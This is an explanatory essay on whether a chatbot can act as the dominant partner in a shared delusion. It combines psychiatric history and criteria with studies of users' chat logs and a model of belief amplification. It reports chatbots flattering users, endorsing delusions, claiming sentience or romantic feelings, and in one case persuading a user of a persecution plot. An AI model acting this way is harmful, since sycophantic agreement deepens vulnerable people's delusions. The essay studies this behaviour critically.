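# Can a chatbot act as the dominant partner in a shared delusion?

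## What a shared delusion is and how a chatbot conversation works

A shared delusion, or *folie à deux* (French for "madness of two"), is a delusion held by two or more closely associated people. In the classic form, one person falls ill first, and a relative or partner who lives with them comes to believe the same thing. Psychiatrists call the first person the inducer, the primary or the dominant partner, and the other the secondary. Since 2025 clinicians and AI researchers have asked whether a chatbot such as ChatGPT can be the inducer.

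A delusion is a false belief that persists despite contrary evidence and that the person's culture or religion does not explain. For example, someone has a delusion if they believe that the neighbours are poisoning the well and take a clean water test as proof that the neighbours bribed the laboratory. Psychosis is the wider state of losing touch with reality. Its signs include delusions, hallucinations (hearing or seeing things that are not there) and badly disordered thought or speech. Mania is mainly a disturbance of mood, with a spell of abnormally high or irritable spirits, great energy, little sleep and racing thoughts. Severe mania can also involve delusions, often grand ones, such as believing that one has a special mission.

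### How the idea arose

Physicians described shared delusions long before the condition had a settled name. *Crime and Folie À Deux*, a review Cambridge University Press put online in 2018, credits William Harvey with a case in 1651 and Sir Kenelm Digby with an excellent clinical description in 1658. The French psychiatrist Jules Baillarger reported cases in 1860 under the name *folie communiquée*, "communicated madness". Baillarger's observations seem to have attracted little notice at first, according to Ernest Pronier's *Étude sur la contagion de la folie* (1892), a Geneva medical thesis for which Pronier assembled 104 cases.

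The term *folie à deux* comes from Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret, whose 1877 paper also proposed conditions for a delusion to pass from an "active" patient to a "receptive" individual. Costa Pereira (2006) quotes these conditions at length in *A loucura como fenômeno transindividual*. In their account, the receptive person must have a weak intelligence, more inclined to docility than to independence, and must live in constant contact with the patient. The delusion must also appeal to a personal interest. Lasègue and Falret wrote that people give in to another's madness only if it offers them a cherished dream, just as they fall for a swindle only if they hope to gain something. Pronier adds that they required the delusion to be plausible.

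Lasègue and Falret thought only the inducer was truly insane. The secondary was "absurdly credulous", a phrase reported in *Crime and Folie À Deux*. Other doctors soon counted some secondaries as insane too. According to *Paranoia in Two Sisters* (1890), a person who accepts an insane companion's delusion out of superstition or ignorance may still be sane, but is ill once they base their conduct on the belief, let it take root and even begin to share the companion's hallucinations. The distinction is still useful because a person may entertain a strange idea for a while, or repeat it, without having a delusion.

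Pronier tested the conditions against his cases and rejected the one about personal interest. Most secondaries had adopted ideas of persecution that would only have harmed them if true, and he concluded that fear is as easy to inspire as hope. He kept the plausibility condition in a weaker form. Quiet, orderly delusions passed most readily when the inducer still seemed sensible, though he knew of cases where people gave in to ideas they had at first recognised as absurd and resisted.

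One case he retells comes from the French psychiatrist Marandon de Montyel. Two sisters, Pauline and Léontine, lived together, and mental illness ran in their family. Léontine, the younger, began to hear insults and nightly noises and came to believe that people were persecuting her. Pauline nursed her and tried to reason with her, arguing that nobody had cause to wish them ill because they were neither famous nor rich and had always done good. Léontine cited what she heard and felt as proof. Their daily arguments pushed Léontine to work her suspicions into a system, and Pauline eventually lost her own reason. Pronier thinks that relatives who lose such arguments day after day grow exhausted and start to feel inferior to the person they cannot persuade, and that this feeling makes them susceptible to the delusion.

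These early accounts have long been influential, despite thin evidence. Lasègue and Falret built assumptions about causes into their description, and Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, argue that later psychiatrists adopted those assumptions with little testing. Diagnostic manuals have since revised the category more than once, and the current American manual, DSM-5, no longer lists it as a separate disorder.

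### Gralnick's four types

In 1942 the psychiatrist Alexander Gralnick reviewed 103 cases and sorted them into four types that earlier authors had described. The types differ in who is ill first and in what happens on separation, when contact between the two people ends. The table follows StatPearls, an online medical reference, except for the separation entries for the simultaneous and induced types, which are inferences from the types' definitions.

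| Type | First described by | Who is ill first | What separation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed (*folie imposée*) | Lasègue and Falret, 1877 | The inducer; the secondary has no psychosis beforehand | The secondary's delusion soon disappears |
| Simultaneous (*folie simultanée*) | Régis, 1880 | Neither; two predisposed people fall ill together | Probably little, since there is no inducer to leave |
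| Communicated (*folie communiquée*) | Marandon de Montyel, 1881 | The inducer; the secondary gives way after long resistance | The secondary keeps the delusion |
| Induced (*folie induite*) | Lehmann, in the 1880s | Both already have a psychosis, and one takes on new delusions from the other | The secondary's earlier psychosis remains; the added delusion may or may not fade |

People who speak of a dominant partner usually mean the imposed type, which is the only type that separation should cure.

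Real patients often fit the table badly. *Folie à deux* (Suresh Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2005) describes a mother in Kerala who had been ill for eight years with what her doctors diagnosed as paranoid schizophrenia. She accused her neighbours of poisoning the drinking water and using black magic to kill her and her son. The son, aged 20, had held similar beliefs for four years. The doctors put the two in separate wards and gave him no drugs for nearly a week, to see whether his illness was imposed or simultaneous. He got worse, so they started antipsychotic medication, and he recovered within a month. They still classed the case as imposed, because the mother had clearly started the belief and had kept her son away from other people, but they conceded that a shared genetic predisposition might account for his illness. A week is also a short time for beliefs he had held for four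 years to fade.

StatPearls advises doctors to reconsider the diagnosis if the delusion persists after separation, but in the communicated type the delusion persists by definition. A delusion that outlasts separation may therefore be the communicated type or an independent illness, and the doctor needs other evidence to tell which.

In another of Pronier's cases, an eye doctor who had become dependent on cocaine prescribed it to his servant for her neuralgia, and she became dependent too. He came to believe that enemies had bored holes in his walls to spy on him. When a colleague objected, the doctor called the servant in as a witness, and she pointed out the same imaginary holes. Pronier declined to call this transmitted madness, since the drug would probably have made her delusional without the doctor's influence. She had taken only the content of her delusion from him. Both recovered after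 six weeks without cocaine.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that engineers first train to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. The model answers a user by generating a likely continuation of its context, which contains the conversation so far and any standing instructions or stored memories. Each reply then becomes part of the context for the next one.

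Suppose a user writes that a colleague's cough is a coded signal, and the chatbot replies that the pattern is worth watching. When the user writes again, the model continues a conversation in which both parties have taken the signal seriously. An endorsement, meaning a message that treats a delusional claim as true, makes further endorsements more likely unless something in the model's training or instructions counteracts this. This is the central mechanism in the account Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) give in *Technological folie à deux*. The chatbot's replies strengthen the user's belief, the user's next messages bring the stronger belief into the context, and the context shapes the next replies. They call this loop bidirectional belief amplification, shortened here to belief amplification.

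Training reinforces the loop. After the first phase, companies commonly have people rate sample replies, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind that scored well. Raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Dohnány and colleagues argue that models learn this preference and become sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The ratings are meant to reflect what is good for the user, but they fail to do so when agreement is pleasant and harmful. Models also tend to abandon a position too readily when a user objects, which makes them very unlike the inducer of the psychiatric literature, whom StatPearls describes as rigid and possessing. However, a model's replies are fluent and confident whether or not they are accurate, and a user may reasonably mistake the tone for knowledge.

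Many consumer chatbots now have a memory feature, which saves facts about the user or draws on past conversations and adds this material to the context of later ones. Without it, a new conversation starts with a clean context. Someone with a growing delusion who starts a new conversation to get a second opinion may therefore not get an independent one, because the new answer may rest on the same material as the first.

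Language models can also play a character. If a user asks for a mystic, a lover or a conscious being trapped in a machine, the model will often write what such a character would say. A long conversation can drift into this without an explicit request. Dohnány and colleagues apply words like "belief" and "delusion" to a chatbot only as shorthand for this capacity, and make no strong claim about what goes on inside the model. This caution is sensible, but researchers can still study the effects of a chatbot's messages, because a reply that confirms a user's suspicion of a plot may affect the user in much the same way whether or not the model holds beliefs.

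### The phrase "technological folie à deux"

Dohnány and colleagues, a group of psychiatrists, neuroscientists and AI researchers based mostly in Oxford and London, posted their paper in July 2025. Press reports had by then linked chatbots to delusions, suicide and an attempted killing, and two of the group, who work in UK mental health clinics, had seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. The group acknowledged that such reports are poor evidence of cause and that much of their proposal was speculative. The phrase still spread quickly. In September 2025, Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues used it in *The Psychogenic Machine* when discussing "AI psychosis", an informal label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms linked with chatbot use. They noted that many of the people in the reported cases already had a mental health condition. By April 2026, *Speaking to No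 One*, a paper on conversational AI, had cited Lasègue and Falret's article alongside that of Dohnány and colleagues.

Dohnány and colleagues claim less than the phrase *folie à deux* suggests. They define it as two people sharing and mutually reinforcing a delusion, and they say that the feedback loop resembles this "in the extreme". They also call the result a "single-person echo chamber", in which users encounter their own interpretations again, distorted and amplified. Lasègue and Falret's inducer brings his own delusion into the household, whereas the echo chamber account would hold even if every delusional idea in the conversation had come from the user.

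Human pairs, too, can divide the inducer's role between them. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* (Schopfer and Eshmawey, 2022) describes a mother and daughter in Geneva who had lived in near-total seclusion for ten years, convinced that the people around them meant them harm. The mother had fallen ill first, and she directed her daughter's answers in joint interviews. But when the mother was in hospital, the daughter reinforced her delusions during visits, until staff strictly limited the visits. Labeling only one of them "dominant" would hide the fact that the mother started the belief and held the authority while the daughter helped sustain it.

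For a chatbot, then, the inducer's role divides into three questions, and the evidence on each is different:

- **Origin.** Did the delusional idea first appear in the chatbot's messages or in the user's? An inducer in the classic sense has the delusion before the secondary does.
- **Authority.** Does the user defer to the chatbot, and accept a claim because the chatbot made it? Pronier thought that an inducer's ascendancy could be real or imaginary, deserved or not, so long as the secondary felt it. By that standard a chatbot needs no actual expertise or will to dominate.
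- **Persistence.** Do the chatbot's replies keep the belief going when it might otherwise have weakened? They could do so even if the user started the belief and steered every conversation about it.

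## Checking a chatbot against the criteria for an inducer

Psychiatrists have written several sets of criteria for shared delusions, all of which assume two people. A chatbot easily meets some of the criteria and meets others only on the user's side. It cannot meet the requirement that the inducer has a delusion, and writers on the subject disagree about how much that matters.

### Four sets of criteria

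Lasègue and Falret had expectations of the inducer as well as conditions for the secondary, such as docility and constant contact. Schopfer and Eshmawey describe the inducer as the more intelligent and dominant of the two. In their summary of the original syndrome, the pair live closely together and apart from other people, the delusion is not bizarre, and the secondary was of sound mind beforehand and recovers soon after separation.

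Dewhurst and Todd proposed a shorter list of criteria in 1956. The partners must be very closely associated, their delusions must be identical or very similar in content, and they must accept, share and support each other's delusions. The list doesn't include who fell ill first or who dominates, so two people who became ill at the same time could meet it.

ICD-10, the World Health Organization's 1992 classification of diseases, calls the condition induced delusional disorder. The diagnosis requires that two or more people share a delusion, support one another in it, and have an unusually close relationship. There must also be evidence, from the timing or other context, that the passive person acquired the delusion through contact with the active one. According to the accompanying description, only one of them has a genuine psychotic disorder, and the other is usually dependent on or subservient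 to that person. Two people who live together and have separate psychotic disorders do not qualify, even if they share some delusions.

DSM-IV, the American psychiatric manual published in 1994, called the condition shared psychotic disorder. *Folie À Trois* (Zuckerberg, Carter and colleagues, 2023) sets out its criteria. A person must develop a delusion in the context of a close relationship with someone who already has an established one, and the two delusions must be similar in content. There must also be no other psychotic disorder, mood disorder, drug or medical condition that better explains the second person's state.

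Dominance matters less in these criteria than the phrase "dominant partner" suggests. Neither Dewhurst and Todd nor DSM-IV includes it, and ICD-10 mentions subservience only as the usual pattern. Case reports rarely discuss it either. In *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, Arnone, Patel and Tan collected 42 cases from 1993 to 2005 and found only five in which the secondary's passive personality appeared as a risk factor, though more secondaries may have been passive than the reports recorded.

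### What DSM-5 and ICD-11 did with the diagnosis

The American Psychiatric Association dropped shared psychotic disorder as a separate diagnosis in DSM-5 (2013) and moved it to a residual category for psychotic disorders that do not fit elsewhere. Enoch, Puri and Ball (2020), in *Folie à deux (et folie à plusiers)*, identify this category by the code 298.8 (F28). Zuckerberg and colleagues quote the entry as "delusional symptoms in the partner of an individual with delusional disorder". The 2022 text revision, DSM-5-TR, has looser wording, which Merck Manuals' *Other Schizophrenia Spectrum and Psychotic Disorders* gives as delusional symptoms "in the context of relationship with an individual with prominent delusions". Under this wording, the inducer no longer has to be a partner or have delusional disorder in particular, but must still be an individual with delusions. On any ordinary reading,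 that rules out a chatbot.

Unbound Medicine's *Shared Delusional Disorder* gives a different account, saying that under DSM-5 everyone involved is diagnosed with delusional disorder, regardless of who held the belief first. The two accounts are compatible if secondaries who meet the full criteria for delusional disorder receive that diagnosis and those who don't are placed in the residual category.

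The World Health Organization made a similar change in ICD-11. CISMeF's *Delusional disorder* shows that induced delusional disorder lost its own code and became a term included under delusional disorder. Find-A-Code's *6A24.Z Delusional disorder, unspecified* lists it only as a synonym in the January 2026 release. The ICD-11 definition requires a delusion, or a set of related ones, that lasts at least three months outside any episode of depression or mania and without the other characteristic symptoms of schizophrenia. It does not mention a second person. Health systems that still use ICD-10 still have the older category, and the German government's health portal explains it to patients in *ICD-Code F24* as having delusions "due to someone close to you".

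A doctor using the current manuals can therefore diagnose a chatbot user without deciding what part the chatbot played. Delusional disorder will not always be the right diagnosis. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) hypothesize that many of the people in published cases may have had acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions appear suddenly and clear up within weeks. If so, those cases would not meet the three-month minimum for delusional disorder. Whether the chatbot is an inducer still matters for treatment, because a doctor who thinks it is sustaining the belief has a reason to interrupt the patient's use of it.

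### Applying the criteria one by one

The table covers the criteria that concern the inducer or the pair. The other criteria, such as the absence of a better explanation for the delusion, concern the user's own health, and a doctor can check them in the usual way.

| Criterion | Who requires it | Can a chatbot meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The inducer already has a delusion | Lasègue and Falret, ICD-10, DSM-IV | No |
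| Close relationship | All four | On the user's side only |
| Similar content | Dewhurst and Todd, ICD-10, DSM-IV | Yes, in what it writes |
| Acceptance and support of each other's belief | Dewhurst and Todd; ICD-10 asks for support | It can support the belief; nobody has shown that it can accept one |
| Contact with the inducer produced the delusion | ICD-10; implied by DSM-IV | In some cases |
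| Dominance | Lasègue and Falret; the usual pattern in ICD-10 | In part |

A delusion is fixed, whereas a chatbot's endorsement of a strange claim depends on the context. The same model may reject the claim in a new conversation or when a different user asks about it. A developer or user can make the endorsement more like a fixed belief by writing a persona. If a company's standing instructions tell a model to present itself as a spirit trapped in a machine, the claim exists before anyone starts a conversation, and the model will repeat it to every user. This would be a reason to look outside the user for the origin of their belief, but the people who wrote the persona presumably do not believe the claim, and the model repeats it consistently because they instructed it to.

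The relationship between a human inducer and secondary is usually long. In the 1993–2005 cases, the secondary had been exposed to the inducer's psychosis for about six years on average, ranging from no time to 28 years. Christopherson and Robertson's *Folie à deux in a Seychellois mother and adult son* cites an earlier author, Floru, who stressed prolonged togetherness with emotional and financial dependence. A chatbot can matter a great deal to someone emotionally, but it seldom controls their rent or food.

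Zuckerberg and colleagues describe a case in which much less closeness may have been enough. A woman with schizophrenia believed that a man she called "the businessman" had stolen her documents, and that hospital staff he was paying were going through her locked-up belongings. Her sister, who lived with her, believed in the businessman without having met him. After the woman befriended another patient on the ward, that patient began to complain that staff were going through her things too. The second patient stopped reporting the delusion shortly after the first went home. The doctors did not know the second patient's diagnosis, so her complaint may have had another cause. But if a friendship between patients on a ward can meet the criterion, months of daily conversation with a chatbot might too, at least on the user's side of the attachment.

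Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, describe how that attachment might form. Some people with psychotic disorders attribute too much intention to others, and a chatbot's fluent replies may lead them to see it as an understanding companion with its own motives. Hudon and Stip propose that this may result in a "digital folie à deux" with the chatbot as a reinforcing partner. They offer this as a hypothesis for research to test and make no causal claim.

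Similar content is the easiest criterion to meet and, for a chatbot, the least informative. In human pairs the delusions are nearly always identical, and a doctor who hears the same unusual story from two people has good reason to think one learned it from the other. A language model continues the text it is given, so its replies will closely match the user's story even when it has contributed nothing to it. The criterion is not met in one common kind of case, where the user is convinced that the chatbot is conscious and the chatbot keeps denying it.

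Dewhurst and Todd require partners to accept each other's delusions as well as support them, but a transcript shows only the support. ICD-10 also requires evidence that contact produced the delusion. For human pairs, doctors often rely on what relatives remember. With a saved chatbot conversation, anyone can check the order in which things were said, but not what the user believed before opening the app.

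### The strict view: a figure of speech

Nielsen and Osler, a phenomenological psychopathologist and a philosopher, think the term *technological folie à deux* is probably more figurative than accurate. Calling the chatbot an inducer attributes psychosis to it, which they consider a peculiar kind of anthropomorphism. They also point to Lasègue and Falret's distinction between the inducer, who is insane, and the secondary, who is merely absurd. Neither description fits, because the AI is not insane and the person may be seriously ill.

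The first objection is correct about the classic definition, but it applies less to Dohnány and colleagues, who use such terms for a chatbot only as shorthand. If a seriously ill secondary ruled out *folie à deux*, as the second objection implies, a large part of the case literature on human pairs would be excluded too. In the two periods that Arnone and his co-authors compared, between 29% and 89% of secondaries had another psychiatric diagnosis, such as schizophrenia, depression or dementia.

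Nielsen and Osler's better argument is that a chatbot has no perspective and no stake in how things are, so its agreement adds nothing to what the user already thought. Another person has an independent view of the world, which corrects, supplements and sometimes resists one's own. A chatbot can still feel like company, however. They call the resulting danger "existential drift", in which someone withdraws into a private world while still feeling rooted in a shared one. On this account the user is lonelier than either person in a *folie à deux*, since those two at least have each other.

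### The functional view: a shared delusion with one believer

Hugh Brosnahan, of the University of Otago's Bioethics Centre, and the independent researcher Izabela Lipińska also assume in *Speaking to No One* that chatbots have no consciousness or beliefs, but they reach a different conclusion. They argue that a shared delusion is a pattern of roles, which a conversation can reproduce even if only one participant believes the delusion. A chatbot, they write, "does not need to believe in order to stabilise belief". In their account, the user supplies the interpretation, conviction and emotional investment, while the chatbot supplies confirmation and continuity.

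Brosnahan and Lipińska also explain why a chatbot's disclaimers may fail to break the pattern. In an exchange they present as typical of clinical reports, a user tells the model that it seems to understand them better than anyone. The model replies that it does not understand things the way people do, and offers to keep helping. The user wonders whether it is limited in what it may say. When the model mentions that it follows guidelines, the user takes this as a sign that it is being restricted. Brosnahan and Lipińska compare the situation to a double bind, a term from family psychiatry for being caught between two incompatible messages when walking away also feels like a loss. Here, the reply tells the user that nobody is there, but its tone is attentive and personal.

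When a wife tells her husband that his theory about the neighbours is wrong, she risks a quarrel, and he may fear losing her. Brosnahan and Lipińska argue that a chatbot's refusal carries no such threat, because the chatbot has nothing to lose, and that users therefore tend to experience it as procedure.

The functional view explains how a belief might persist, but it explains much less about where one comes from. Its proponents describe the chatbot as a permissive environment and reject the idea that it is a primary cause of psychosis. They also stretch the older concept considerably, because they hold that the two parties share the form of a relationship and that the user's central error may concern the chatbot itself. A user who thinks a chatbot is secretly conscious would fit their account even if every reply denied it, but would not have a shared delusion under Dewhurst and Todd's criteria,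 ICD-10 or DSM-IV. Their argument is philosophical, as they acknowledge, and needs support from studies of real conversations.

### Reversing the roles

The roles may also be reversed, with the user as the inducer and the chatbot as the secondary. In many conversations this fits Lasègue and Falret's description better, because the user arrives with an established delusion and the chatbot is docile, has no one else to consult during the conversation and gives way when the user insists. The chatbot also elaborates on the delusion, as human secondaries do. In Arnone and his co-authors' summary of the original syndrome, the delusion passes to healthy people "who elaborate on" it, and a model given a theory about coded coughs can readily supply a history, a motive and a name for the conspiracy.

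Treating the user as the inducer and the chatbot as the secondary also has problems. A chatbot cannot have delusions, so the user is still the only believer. Doctors worry about the secondary because a previously healthy person has become deluded, but here the secondary is software and the inducer is the patient. The reversal is still useful because in many cases the right question is what happens to a deluded person when somebody agrees with everything they say.

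Human pairs do not always keep the same roles either. Robert Bankier published "Role Reversal in Folie à Deux" in 1988. *Reversal of roles in folie à deux associated with manic-depressive illness*, a 1992 report, describes two sisters with no psychiatric history who became manic at the same time on holiday. One was clearly deluded and the other shared her beliefs. Both recovered. Eighteen months later, the sister who had shared the beliefs became depressed, and the other took on her suicidal ideas. *Induced psychotic disorder*, a review built around a family in which roles also reversed, concludes that influence can go both ways and that doctors sometimes find it hard to tell the inducer from the recipient.

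The sisters swapped roles between two separate episodes. With a chatbot, the lead might change several times in an evening. For example, the user suggests that a number is significant, the chatbot connects it to a prophecy, and the user then asks what the prophecy requires. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre, who has reviewed chat logs from people who became delusional, doubts that the labels "primary" and "secondary" apply. In *How AI Chatbot Use Can Cause "Digital Folie à Deux"* (2026), he writes that there is "no clear primary or secondary" and that user and chatbot build the delusion together through mutual encouragement. This is his impression from the logs he has read, and he gives no count of who introduced which idea. Still, it is the most natural reading when both sides are adding material, and it does not require deciding that one party dominated throughout.

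### Must an inducer believe the delusion?

ICD-10 and DSM-IV both assume that the inducer is deluded. In the review by Arnone and his co-authors, the inducers had diagnoses ranging from schizophrenia to depression and, in one case, obsessive-compulsive disorder. None was a healthy person who had made the story up. This does not show that the inducer must be deluded, because cases are reported as *folie à deux* only when someone has found a delusion in both people.

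In a hypothetical case, a man who wants his wife to stay at home tells her that the neighbours are watching her. He hides her letters, blames the neighbours for the loss, and answers every doubt with new "evidence", knowing that none of it is true. After two years she is certain of the plot and no argument can change her mind. If he believed the story, a psychiatrist using ICD-10 might call him the inducer. Because he doesn't, there is no shared delusion. Yet her belief may be just as firm whether or not he believes it, since she hears the same words from the same person. Lasègue and Falret allowed for this possibility when they compared giving in to another's madness with falling for a swindle, since a swindler does not believe his own pitch.

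The example suggests that an inducer must hold a delusion for it to be *shared*, but may not need to hold it to produce it in someone else. A person can start a false belief in someone, have authority over them and keep the belief going, all without holding it. If so, a lack of belief does not by itself rule a chatbot out of any of these three roles.

Unlike a human inducer, a chatbot usually has neither a plan nor a conviction to hold it to one story. The husband pursues his purpose for two years, remembers which lies he has told, and acts to stop his wife's doubts when he notices them. A sincere inducer is about as persistent without planning to be, because conviction makes people consistent. Léontine, the younger of the two sisters in Marandon de Montyel's case, felt persecuted every day, so she argued with Pauline daily. A chatbot is more like an obliging acquaintance who agrees with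 whatever people say and embroiders it a little. Such a person can harm someone who is becoming paranoid, mostly by strengthening ideas that person already has. We should therefore expect an agreeable chatbot to be better at sustaining delusions than at imposing them, unless a persona or stored memory gives it a settled story of its own.

Whether the secondary believes the inducer is sincere may also matter. A wife who discovered that her husband was lying about their shared belief would have a strong reason to give it up. Similarly, a user who understands that a model tends to agree with people has a reason to discount its agreement, but may still find it persuasive late at night.

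### Authority without control

A chatbot has several of the qualities that Lasègue and Falret expected in a dominant partner. It is articulate, knowledgeable and patient, and it replies at any hour. Pronier thought that a human inducer's relatives gave in because losing the same argument every day wore them out. An agreeable chatbot does not wear users down this way, because it tends to concede when they push back.

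The user is also plainly the dominant party in terms of control, with powers that few human secondaries have. Pierre recalls a ten-year-old boy admitted to hospital with his mother, who had schizophrenia. The boy had few other social contacts, and he trusted and repeated what she told him. He could not replace her or instruct her to be more sceptical. A chatbot's user can change its persona or make it more sceptical with a one-sentence instruction, and can also ask for a new answer, clear the memory or delete the account.

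A user who controls the conversation can nevertheless treat the chatbot as an authority. People who consult a fortune-teller choose the appointment, ask the questions and pay the bill, and some still rearrange their lives around the answers. In a summary of his case report *You're Not Crazy*, about a young woman who became psychotic after prolonged chatbot use, Pierre lists attributing "godlike" qualities to chatbots among the possible risk factors. A user can even create this authority by telling a model to speak as an oracle and treating its answers as revelation, which gives the user's own ideas more weight when the model repeats them.

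Pierre describes users who treat the chatbot as a god but push back when its safety measures discourage their fanciful ideas. Someone who deferred to the chatbot would accept its corrections as well as its praise. If these users accept only the replies that support their belief and attribute the others to censorship, the chatbot has authority over them only when it agrees with them. It may still make the belief much more credible to them, but it could not talk them out of it, whereas a dominant human partner who had changed his mind perhaps could.

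## Measuring who drives the belief in a conversation

Researchers have used saved chatbot conversations, with both simulated and real users, to measure how each side's messages change after the other's. Another group has worked out how an ideally rational person would respond to an agreeable chatbot. The results are much clearer about how a belief persists than about how it starts.

### A simulation with a language model on both sides

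The belief amplification account, which Dohnány and colleagues published in *Nature Mental Health* in March 2026, attributes the growth of a belief partly to the user's own habits of thought. People give extra weight to information that fits what they already believe, and they tend to reason towards comforting conclusions. A chatbot's agreement will therefore influence a user with these habits more than its doubts will. People with psychosis may be at greater risk, because many of them form confident beliefs on little evidence. As evidence on authority, Dohnány and colleagues cite a general knowledge experiment in which people's beliefs shifted more when they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious mattered less.

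To test whether the loop would run at all, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play both parts in 300 conversations. One copy played a user with a set level of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that was merely inquisitive. Every conversation began with the user saying that their team had not invited them to lunch and that it felt intentional. Each conversation lasted ten turns, and a separate copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

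Dohnány and colleagues found that each side's paranoia predicted the other's next message, with a coefficient of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user (zero would mean no link). These figures control for the pairing of personas, the point in the conversation and each side's tendency to repeat its own earlier tone.

The simulated user was a language model instructed to be paranoid, so the 0.374 measures how one instance of GPT-4o-mini responds to another. A real person might respond differently, for example by remembering that the colleague who organised the lunch was new, losing interest, or calling a friend. Dohnány and colleagues accept that the simulation can reveal little about human thinking. They put more weight on how the chatbot adapts to a user's paranoia in unhelpful ways. But the chatbot also had a persona written in advance, meant to imitate how a model might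 behave after a long conversation. The simulation also cannot show which partner would start the delusion, because the researchers wrote the simulated user's opening line.

### What nineteen people's chat logs contain

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected real chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, or from their families. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group, and some had already told their stories to journalists. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

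The team wrote 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as claiming that the chatbot is sentient. Another language model then applied the codes. A message counted as endorsing a delusion if it explicitly treated an impossible or extremely implausible idea as true. Fiction, jokes, figures of speech and widely held beliefs such as common religions did not count.

On average across participants, 15.5% of a user's messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 29.4% of the chatbot's. Chatbots also ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. These rates don't show that the chatbots led. A chatbot that endorsed every idea its user hinted at would have a higher rate than the user without having introduced any of them. A long reply also has more room for an endorsement than a short question.

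Moore and colleagues do not count how often the user or the chatbot voiced a delusional idea first, and they leave the question of who drives the beliefs to a companion study. In their short summaries of the logs, the user seems to lead in some cases and the chatbot in others. One user asked for mind-blowing insights about philosophy and reality, and the chatbot came up with a new physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together. Another came to believe that they had invented a way to see into the future, based on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of some physics. A third was discussing whether AI was sentient and cited articles and friends' accounts as evidence that it was not. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others were trying to suppress. In that case the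 chatbot seems to have introduced the persecutory idea, and the user believed it over their friends.

In other logs, the user seems to have expressed the belief first. One asked the chatbot to list "my powers I have currently in my body", which takes the powers for granted. Another invented a ritual greeting to check that the chatbot was still the same one, and later came to believe the chatbot was building a special AI system for them. Some cases have no clear starting point. One participant used the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

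In the logs, chatbots also quickly followed their users' lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also tended to continue more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. But these are correlations, and both parties to a romantic exchange will keep producing romantic messages whichever of them is keeping it going. Jared Moore was suitably cautious in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026), saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals.

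### Four pathways of influence

To separate the two sides' contributions, researchers have to test whether the chatbot's messages help predict the user's next message after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) does this with a statistical model fitted to 390,447 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots, using the same method of labelling endorsements. Users endorsed a delusion in 27,677 messages and chatbots in 59,822.

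Their model has four pathways along which one endorsement can make another more likely:

- **User to chatbot**, which they call belief mirroring.
- **Chatbot to user**, or belief reinforcement.
- **Chatbot to itself**, or self-consistency maintenance. The chatbot's earlier endorsements make its later ones more likely.
- **User to self**, or belief entrenchment.

The model works in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds, and adding 1 multiplies them by about 2.7. For each message, the model adds the influence of two pathways to a baseline:

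log-odds that the user endorses = baseline + β(chatbot to user) × z(chatbot to user) + β(user to self) × z(user to self)

log-odds that the chatbot endorses = baseline + β(user to chatbot) × z(user to chatbot) + β(chatbot to itself) × z(chatbot to itself)

Each z is a running total of past endorsements along one pathway, with older ones counting for less. Each β is the strength of that pathway. Before each new message, the model updates the running total:

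new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

Here u is the number of fresh endorsements since the same speaker's previous message, usually 0 or 1, and λ is the decay rate, so influence fades faster when λ is higher. The half-life, the number of turns it takes for half the influence to disappear, is 0.69/λ. Only turns by the speaker being influenced count, so a half-life of two turns on the user-to-chatbot pathway would mean two chatbot replies. All four totals return to zero when a new conversation begins.

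The first three columns of figures below are Mehta and colleagues' estimates for an average participant. The last three, calculated by putting those estimates into the update rule, show how much a single endorsement adds to the log-odds of the next three messages on its pathway.

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Decay rate (λ) | Half-life (turns) | Next message | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
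| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

The figure of 5.68 overstates the user's advantage, because the update rule applies the decay once before an endorsement has any effect. This pathway decays so fast that only 1.25 is left by the time the chatbot replies. The user's immediate effect on the chatbot is therefore a little over twice the chatbot's immediate effect on the user, whereas the β values alone would suggest more than four times.

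### A worked example

Suppose someone opens a conversation by writing that a colleague's cough is a coded signal. The chatbot's reply would have had about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion if no earlier message had endorsed one. The user's message adds 1.25 to the log-odds, which raises the chance to about 21%.

If the chatbot endorses the idea, its reply and the user's first message together give the user's second message about a 15% chance of endorsing a delusion. If the chatbot replies without endorsing the idea, the chance is about 10%.

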